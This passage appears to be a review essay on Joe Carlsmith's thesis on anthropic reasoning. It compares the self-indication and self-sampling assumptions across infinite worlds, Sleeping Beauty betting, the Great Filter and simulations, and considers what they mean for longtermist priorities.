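Under SIA, a hypothesis with a tiny prior can still come out ahead, because SIA multiplies the prior by the number of people with your experiences, and a hypothesis can make that number as large as anyone likes. Carlsmith's example is a Graham's number of copies of you hidden in your closet, all having exactly your experiences. (Graham's number is a finite number far too large to write out in ordinary notation.) It is hard to set a prior low enough to offset multiplication by that number. SIA would also give a large boost to the hypothesis that a civilisation is using all its computers to simulate your present moment over and over.

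Carlsmith compares this problem to Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises you an outcome so valuable that even a minute chance of it dominates your decision. He still believes that saving lives is good even though people can invent stories about vast numbers of them, and he wants to treat SIA with the same patience. That is a reason not to abandon SIA immediately, but it solves neither problem.

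If more people always count in a world's favour, an infinite number should count most. Carlsmith thinks the best version of SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people in your situation. But a finite universe is still a serious scientific possibility, and anyone in one who used SIA would be certain of something false. He offers a partial defence using his picture of God drawing possible people from a hat. If the hat holds infinitely many people, a finite number of draws has no chance of picking you, so your existence rules out a finite number of draws. He admits in the thesis that this defence is not very comforting, because it relies on one of the picture's least attractive features.

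SIA then gives no guidance about which infinite world you are in. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. If the coin lands heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue; if it lands tails, everyone has red. You see that your jacket is red, which surely favours tails. But infinitely many people have red jackets either way, so SIA multiplies both priors by infinity and the result is undefined. In conversation with Carlsmith, Paul Christiano called it a double whammy that SIA makes you certain you are in an infinite world and then breaks down there.

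Carlsmith finds that SSA does little better. It divides the number of people in red by the number in the reference class, and here both are infinite. In other cases it leads to the opposite certainty. Once you know that you belong to some finite group, such as the people on Earth, that group is a vanishingly small fraction of an infinite reference class, so SSA rules out the infinite world. Carlsmith allows that this may be slightly less bad, partly because in many infinite worlds you could never narrow down your location that far.

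Both rules could use limits instead. You could take a sphere of space, find the fraction of people in it who wear red, and see what that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. SSA would then favour tails by a million to one. SIA could similarly use the density of people like you. But the limit may not exist, and relativity makes it harder to define the expanding region. The answer also depends on where people stand. In the heads world, infinitely many people wear each colour, so God could rearrange them until every second person wore red, without creating anyone or changing anyone's jacket.

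Even within one infinite world, you can't divide your credence equally among everyone who might be you. If each share is above zero, the shares add up to more than one, and if each is zero, they add up to zero. Cosmologists face a version of this difficulty, the measure problem, and haven't agreed on a solution. So infinity gives little reason to prefer SSA, but the difficulty is more pressing for SIA, because SIA implies that we live in the kind of world where it fails.

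### Counting people and explaining the rule

Christiano also objected that SIA requires a definite number of observers. Suppose a computer is running a mind and someone gradually splits it into two slices, each performing the same computation. It is unclear when one observer becomes two, or whether that question even has a sharp answer, and quantum mechanics may raise similar problems. Carlsmith admits he hasn't thought much about this, but he again replies that SSA also requires counting the same people.

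Carlsmith is more bothered by the lack of a convincing story about why SIA should be true. On the hat picture, you are extraordinarily lucky to exist. A critic can ask why you should accept a picture on which something so improbable happened, when SSA lets you take your existence for granted.

In the fourth essay, Carlsmith tries another approach, in which God tosses two coins. If the first lands tails, he creates both Alice and Bob. If it lands heads, he creates only one of them, and the second coin decides which. You wake up and learn that you are Bob. Bob exists in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the first coin landed heads in one of those three, so the probability of heads is 1/3. This looks like ordinary conditional probability, with no special weight for larger populations. SSA gives 1/2, because when both people exist it counts the chance that you would have been Alice.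 Suppose you don't yet know who you are. You would answer 1/3 whether you learned you were Bob or Alice, so it seems you should answer 1/3 already.

The example makes SIA look much less strange. But it begins with two named people, either of whom might not have existed, and the dispute is partly about whether you should think of yourself as a particular person who might not have existed. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the example explains what the world is like if SIA is right, and he thinks it is hard to fully believe the theory without such an explanation.

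### What readers proposed

The fourth of Carlsmith's essays drew a small audience on LessWrong, where it has a score of 13 and 20 comments, 12 of them by one user, Gurkenglas.

In the highest-rated comment, a user called Ape in the coat asks why anyone should have to choose between two theories with such strange results. He or she proposes updating on anthropic evidence only when the update follows from both SIA and SSA. This would avoid the presumptuous philosopher, the doomsday argument and the swerving boulder, while still letting you learn from your red jacket when the population is fixed.

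The proposal runs into trouble when someone learns things in stages. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates one person in red if it lands heads, or one in red and a million in blue if it lands tails. Before the lights come on, you can't see your colour. SIA favours tails and SSA stays at 1/2, so the proposal leaves you at 1/2. When the lights come on and you see red, SSA favours heads and SIA gives 1/2, so you stay at 1/2. But you were certain to see red if the coin landed heads, and had about a one in a million chance of it if tails. You have ignored strong evidence, much as Bostrom does when he changes the reference class.

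Carlsmith asks why, if SIA is right, he can move around without bumping into copies of himself, and Gurkenglas took up this worry. If you close your eyes and forget who you are, SIA should lead you to expect a densely populated world, but you open them on what looks like the home planet of a young civilisation. Another user, avturchin, answered that SIA favours large numbers of people rather than crowding, and that we might be in a simulation run by a much larger civilisation. Carlsmith's own answer is that SIA counts only people who share your evidence, which includes an apparently uncrowded world. That makes SIA compatible with what we see, but Gurkenglas was asking whether SIA would have led us to expect it. Carlsmith concedes that there may be a good objection here.

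### Weighting people by their descriptions

Other readers asked Carlsmith to consider UDASSA, a theory that Wei Dai proposed on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected. The name combines the "Universal Distribution" with the "Absolute Self-Selection Assumption". To assign priors with the Universal Distribution, you choose a general-purpose computer and give more weight to shorter programs. UDASSA applies this to the question of who you are. In the usual version, one part of a program describes a world and another picks out an observer in it, and you are more likely to be someone whose world and location take less code to specify.

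In his follow-up essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with identical people in numbered rooms, where a program picks out a person by writing the room number in binary. Each extra digit makes you a third as likely to be that person. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1. The weights shrink quickly enough to have a finite total even if there are infinitely many rooms. Extra people count for less and less, which limits how far a huge population can raise a theory's probability. This limit gives thirders a way out of the argument from Sleeping Beauty, which they had seemed to lack.

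Carlsmith thinks this drawback is too serious. The people in the rooms are exactly alike and equally real, and it is hard to see why the number on the door should affect how likely you are to be each of them. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. UDASSA gives room 1 a probability of 75%, but Carlsmith doesn't expect to walk out and find that he was in room 1 three times out of four. Weakening the penalty for long descriptions to avoid this would again favor theories with larger populations, which brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem.

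Room numbers are also only an illustration. Nobody knows what the shortest program for picking out a real observer is, and it depends on the choice of computer. A program that selected at random from a reference class would behave like SSA. Carlsmith concluded that the Universal Distribution might be a good model of reasoning in general, but that we have almost no idea what it implies about anthropics. The essay has a score of 18 and no comments on the EA Forum.

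### Adelstein's defence

Some later writers accept SIA's conclusions more readily than Carlsmith does. Matthew Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, cites the thesis and argues that SIA is the only way to avoid the doomsday argument and stranger arguments like it. In one case, a machine will guarantee humanity an enormous future unless the next hundred hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. He argues that anyone who rejects SIA should expect the royal flushes, just as a supporter of SSA should expect the boulder to swerve.

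Carlsmith also considers the reply, which he finds in Builes, that you shouldn't update on being early. This reply would suit Clifton's minimal reference class. Suppose you don't know when you were born and are undecided between a short history and a long one. If you learn that you were born late, you can rule out the short history. If learning that you were born early leaves your credences unchanged, then learning when you were born can only make you more confident of a long history. But if you can foresee that, you should be more confident already. This is a serious problem for Clifton's position, and it doesn't depend on any view about personal identity.

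Adelstein grants that SIA can make you confident that something improbable happened in the past. If a poker game a century ago decided whether the universe would become infinite, and only a run of royal flushes would have made it so, you should believe that the run occurred. He finds this no stranger than inferring from present evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. SIA doesn't justify the same confidence about a game that hasn't happened yet, just as it doesn't justify the high-roller's being confident about the untossed coin.

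Carlsmith argues that rejecting SIA is presumptuous too. He imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us. Under SSA, a philosopher should tell them that their data must be wrong, because if it were right, we would be improbably late among all humans.

Carlsmith counts certainty about an infinite world as a drawback, but Adelstein goes further and accepts that every possible person probably exists. He points out that some philosophers' views already imply this, such as David Lewis's claim that all possible worlds are real. This makes the conclusion less eccentric, but it leaves open how to compare two infinite worlds.

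In the forum post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, Adelstein credits Carlsmith with showing that many of SIA's worst results follow from arguments that are very hard to reject. He compares people to jars, since the more jars someone makes, the more likely any particular possible jar is to be among them. One commenter replied that the faults of SSA are no defence of SIA, and that you should reason as a random pick from possible people only if some process picked you that way. Otherwise, the commenter said, you should investigate how you came to exist. This advice is sensible when the process is known, as it is with jars, but nobody has described a process that selects which possible people become actual, and Carlsmith says SIA lacks this explanation.

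## From belief to action: betting and practical priorities

Even without an explanation of how possible people become actual, one might choose between SIA and SSA by asking which leads to better bets. Sleeping Beauty seems to favour SIA on this test. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can bet $10 at even odds that the coin landed heads. A halfer thinks this is fair and accepts. But she bets once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, so she gains $10 half the time and loses $20 the other half, an average loss of $5. A thirder would insist on winning $20 for heads, and would break even.

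Carlsmith favours SIA but doesn't rely on this argument. How you should bet depends on your decision theory and whose money you care about, as well as your credences, and these are unusually hard to separate in anthropic cases.

### The one-fifth bet

Under causal decision theory, you consider only an act's effects. Under evidential decision theory, you also consider what your choice is evidence of, as with the button that seemed to save the puppy. Under updateless decision theory, you do what you would have committed to doing before you got your present evidence.

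If the coin landed tails, Beauty faces the same choice at both wakings and will almost certainly decide the same way each time. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory and cares about the money at both wakings. Even if she is a halfer, with credence one half in heads, accepting the bet means losing $20 across the two wakings if the coin landed tails. She will therefore demand $20 for heads, as the thirder does in the simple argument.

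A thirder who reasons this way needs to win $40 on heads to break even, because she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to lose $20 if the coin landed tails. Anyone who inferred her credence from a bet of $40 against $10 would conclude that she gives heads a probability of only 1/5.

The table shows how much each Beauty must win on heads before she will risk $10 at each tails waking.

| | Counts only the present bet | Counts both tails bets |
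|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $10 | $20 |
| Thirder | $20 | $40 |

The middle column describes a Beauty who follows causal decision theory, or one who doesn't care what happens to her at the other waking. Either a halfer or a thirder could therefore demand $20. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that someone who combines SSA with evidential decision theory generally acts like someone who combines SIA with causal decision theory.

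The $40 demand is awkward for the thirder because on Sunday she would want to behave differently. Suppose the bet wins her $30 on heads and loses her $20 on tails. On Sunday, when she gives heads one half, it is worth $5 to her on average. Once she wakes, she gives heads one third and expects to lose about $3.33 by accepting, so she refuses. SSA doesn't reliably avoid this problem. In Dorr's version with the bell, SSA also gives heads one third and leads to the same betting decision.

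Carlsmith replies that such conflicts are common outside anthropics. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 in the city. You would like to be someone who pays. But according to both causal and evidential decision theory, you should keep the money once you are in the city, so the driver expects you not to pay and leaves you in the desert. If you want to be someone who pays, you can just pay, without persuading yourself of something false about what will happen if you don't. Similarly, a thirder who dislikes the one-fifth bet can change how she bets and keep her credence at one third.

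### Belief without betting

Carlsmith's wider claim is that what to believe and how to bet are separate questions. In his example, someone tossed a coin to decide whether to poison a sandwich. You might refuse an even bet that pays $100 if it is poisoned, because you would then have little use for the money, yet still think the chance of poison is one half. When he wonders whether the universe contains a vast number of copies of him, he takes himself to be asking what the world is like, and he thinks you often need some view about that before you can decide how to bet.

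A commenter on the EA Forum objected that credences then have no role. An evidential reasoner who wants to bet at odds of one third needs a credence of one half, which is SSA's answer. Another commenter suggested treating credences as a scoring system that people choose for a purpose. Carlsmith answered that the main arguments for SIA don't rely on evidential decision theory. You can accept the argument from the bell, or think an untossed coin has an even chance of landing heads, without any view about correlated choices. Beauty can also bet as she likes, whatever her credence.

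That reply shows that SIA has support apart from betting, but it doesn't fully explain what makes a credence of one third accurate. As Armstrong points out, someone who gives a probability of one half expects to be wrong half the time, and in Beauty's case that could mean half of her wakings or half of the experiments. Suppose she states a probability p for heads at each waking, and her penalty is the square of her error. Adding up the penalties gives an expected total of ½(1 − p)² + ½(2p²), which is smallest when p is 1/3. Averaging them within each experiment gives an expected penalty of ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest when p is 1/2. So even measuring accuracy requires choosing how to count the wakings. Carlsmith considers a related worry, that Beauty should care about the accuracy of her other self's beliefs, and leaves it open.

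### Doing without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary chance of each world, the agent's values, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations will choose alike. The agent works out which policy would do best if everyone whose choice is linked to its own followed it, and then follows that policy.

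In his main example, each time Beauty wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at price x and cares about her total gain across wakings, her expected gain is ½[2(1 − x) − x], so she should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder seemingly would. If she cares about her average gain per waking instead, the expected value is ½[(1 − x) − x], so she should pay only up to £1/2, like a halfer. Neither calculation uses a probability that it is Monday or a probability of heads given that she is awake.

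Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White if the coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores losses in the world where only Snow White exists and should pay up to £2/3. If she also regards whichever identical person exists in the heads world as herself, she should pay no more than £1/2.

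This approach also changes the presumptuous philosopher case. If the larger universe contains a trillion times as many philosophers like her, and she wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, she will bet on it at odds of a trillion to one, because a trillion others win along with her if she is right. If she cares only about herself, in the sense that leads to SSA-like bets, she will accept no worse than even odds. It reinterprets the doomsday argument as a fact about some people's values, which can make them bet as if they feared extinction even when they don't think it likely. Someone who wants to raise average wealth will prefer £1 if some unrelated event occurs to £1 if humanity survives, even when the two are equally likely, because an extra pound raises the average less in a larger population.

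Adding up gains does not exactly match SIA. A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares a theory on which life is certain on Earth and exists nowhere else with one on which every planet has an even chance of life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes life here twice as likely. An altruist using Armstrong's theory gives more weight to the second, because it contains many more people who reason as we do, even though they live on other planets.

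Carlsmith finds the programme interesting but thinks it leaves the questions about belief unanswered. He also asks how you could decide what to commit to without credences, and whether the starting probabilities might already involve anthropic questions. Armstrong's theory has the advantage of handling some infinite cases in which SIA and SSA both fail, provided the agents have bounded utilities or finitely many options. But it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the universe is infinite.

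Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed these topics with Carlsmith, pointed out that a defender of SIA might end up acting like a defender of SSA. A thirder who becomes updateless to avoid the one-fifth bet will demand $20 on heads, as will an evidential halfer who cares about both wakings. Shulman compared such a thirder to a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith concedes that the criticism may be right. He replies that he hasn't yet worked out how all these choices interact, and that people who are selfish or who reject updateless theories still need to know whether to believe the doomsday argument.

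### A filter ahead of us

SIA blocks the standard doomsday argument, but Katja Grace found that it leads to a different one. Something must explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. Robin Hanson called this explanation the Great Filter, meaning one or more steps between lifeless matter and large-scale space settlement that hardly anything gets past. The filter could lie in our past, if intelligent life rarely evolves, or in our future, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves or otherwise never spread.

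To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and fit the empty sky equally well. On the early-filter hypothesis, two civilisations reach our stage and one of them settles space. On the late-filter hypothesis, 200 reach our stage and only one settles space. Before any anthropic reasoning, our chance of settling space is the average of 1/2 and 1/200, or about 25%. If each civilisation contains equally many people who might be you, SIA favours the late filter by 100 to 1, and our chance falls to about 1%.

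*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* raises the question of why SIA avoids the original doomsday argument but not the two-dimensional one. In the original, the extra people know they are not you, so SIA doesn't count them. In the two-dimensional version, they live at our own stage, and each extra civilisation is another place where someone might have your evidence. Switching to SSA doesn't easily avoid the conclusion, because SSA gives a similar result when applied to the filter.

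Hanson took the result seriously and discussed it in a blog post titled *Very Bad News*. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, drew a testable prediction from a related model. In their model, civilisations reach our stage at rate γ, a fraction q of them expand, and these spread in all directions at speed v. The share of space still empty today is exp(−γqv³s), where s is a constant. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space, as we do, is proportional to γ times that share. Their prior spreads γ evenly over many orders of magnitude. Averaging over γ then multiplies the prior for each q by 1/q and for each v by 1/v³, because there is room for more civilisations like ours if fewer civilisations expand or they expand more slowly.

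The effect on speed is so large that someone evenly divided between a maximum speed of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become about 99.9% confident of the lower figure. Olson and Ord therefore expected Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft at 20% of light speed, to meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, that would also discredit the model's pessimism about survival. It would count against SIA, the expansion model and the prior for γ taken together, so it would not by itself show that SIA was wrong.

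The effect on q is harder to undo. A complete search of the sky that found nobody would cancel the shift in v but not the shift in q. One also can't assume that most civilisations survive but choose not to expand, because if q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then choosing to expand, SIA lowers both.

### Simulations and infinite worlds

These calculations leave out simulated people. Carlsmith cites an argument by Shulman and Mark Xu that SIA favours the hypothesis that we are in a simulation much more strongly than it favours a late filter. The invented example could include a third hypothesis, on which one civilisation succeeds and then simulates two million civilisations at our stage. If this hypothesis was as likely as the others beforehand, SIA would now favour it over the late filter by 10,000 to 1. In the comments on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens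 model*, a reader calls the late-filter argument self-undermining for a similar reason, and the report's author agrees that SIA doesn't imply doom once the model includes simulations.

This might not be much of a relief. Simulating a civilisation that filled a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one that stopped at our stage, so a simulation of us would probably end before we got there. A LessWrong reader also pointed out that the late-filter argument returns in full if you assume that we are not simulated. Someone who thinks our choices matter much more if we are not simulated might reasonably act on that assumption even while thinking it unlikely. Shulman and Xu don't endorse using SIA here, and prefer something closer to Armstrong's approach.

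Carlsmith thinks that both arguments stop too soon, because stranger worlds, like one full of simulations of your present moment, would probably contain even more people like you. SIA also implies certainty that we live in an infinite world, but gives no way to compare infinite worlds. If infinitely many people are in your situation whether the filter is early or late, SIA doesn't imply that a late filter means more of them. Olson and Ord get an answer by counting civilisations per unit of volume, but that brings back the problems with using densities. Carlsmith is therefore unsure what SIA implies about the real world. That uncertainty seems right, and it applies to the alarming results as much as to the comforting ones.

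### The train to crazy town

The introduction to Carlsmith's thesis connects this with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and some think it is *the* key priority. Much of the case for the stronger view rests on the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled space. That future is less likely if we face a late filter or live in a simulation, and if the universe is infinite, it is hard to say how much a finite number of lives adds.

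Critics often object that longtermism is too weird. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compares following philosophical arguments to riding a "train to crazy town", with some people getting off before longtermism and others staying on. Carlsmith argues that the same willingness to follow large numbers also leads to SIA, simulations and infinite ethics, and that this way of reasoning eventually breaks down. Cotra said that seeing these later stops made her more sympathetic to people who had got off earlier.

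Carlsmith thinks people should follow these arguments as far as they can, because existing may be evidence about the world, and reasoning badly about it can leave you wrongly convinced that doom is near. But he would be slow to base high-stakes decisions on them, especially where they conflict with common sense or seem merely clever. He notes that many longtermists already work this way. They try to prevent pandemics and great-power war, which is worth doing even if you care only about people alive today.

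Carlsmith proposes what he calls "wisdom longtermism", which focuses on reaching a civilisation wise and capable enough to understand these questions and act on the answers. Welfare longtermism focuses instead on the well-being of future people. The two can recommend different choices. Someone who values each extra galaxy of happy people equally should give up a guaranteed galaxy for a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion, because the gamble is worth a hundred galaxies on average. Carlsmith suggests that someone who mainly wants a wise and reasonably well-resourced civilisation might refuse the gamble.

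In a long interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith took the same practical position, though anthropics came up only in passing. He suggested testing a strange argument by asking whether it recommends something better than leaving the matter to wiser people later. He thought a few people should check whether any of these problems need an answer now. He also warned against assuming that a civilisation that survives will automatically become wise.

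Others would give anthropics less weight than Carlsmith does. One LessWrong commenter argued that if you take account of the empty sky, you should also take account of nuclear weapons, the United Nations and everything else you know, which amounts to ordinary forecasting. Another thought that being this person at this time needs no explanation, and so rejected both SIA and SSA. The first commenter is right that specific evidence matters, but a supporter of SIA can use all of it and still multiply by the number of people who share it. Carlsmith is instead cautious because nobody yet knows how to do that multiplication in an infinite world.

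Leaving these questions to our successors also assumes that we will have some. Carlsmith acknowledges that if we live in a simulation, or if nearly every civilisation at our stage fails, there may be nobody wiser to take over, whatever we do. SIA seems to make both possibilities more likely. In the model that Olson and Ord use, the estimate of q returns to its original value only when humanity begins its own expansion into space, which would be too late to help us decide how careful to be.
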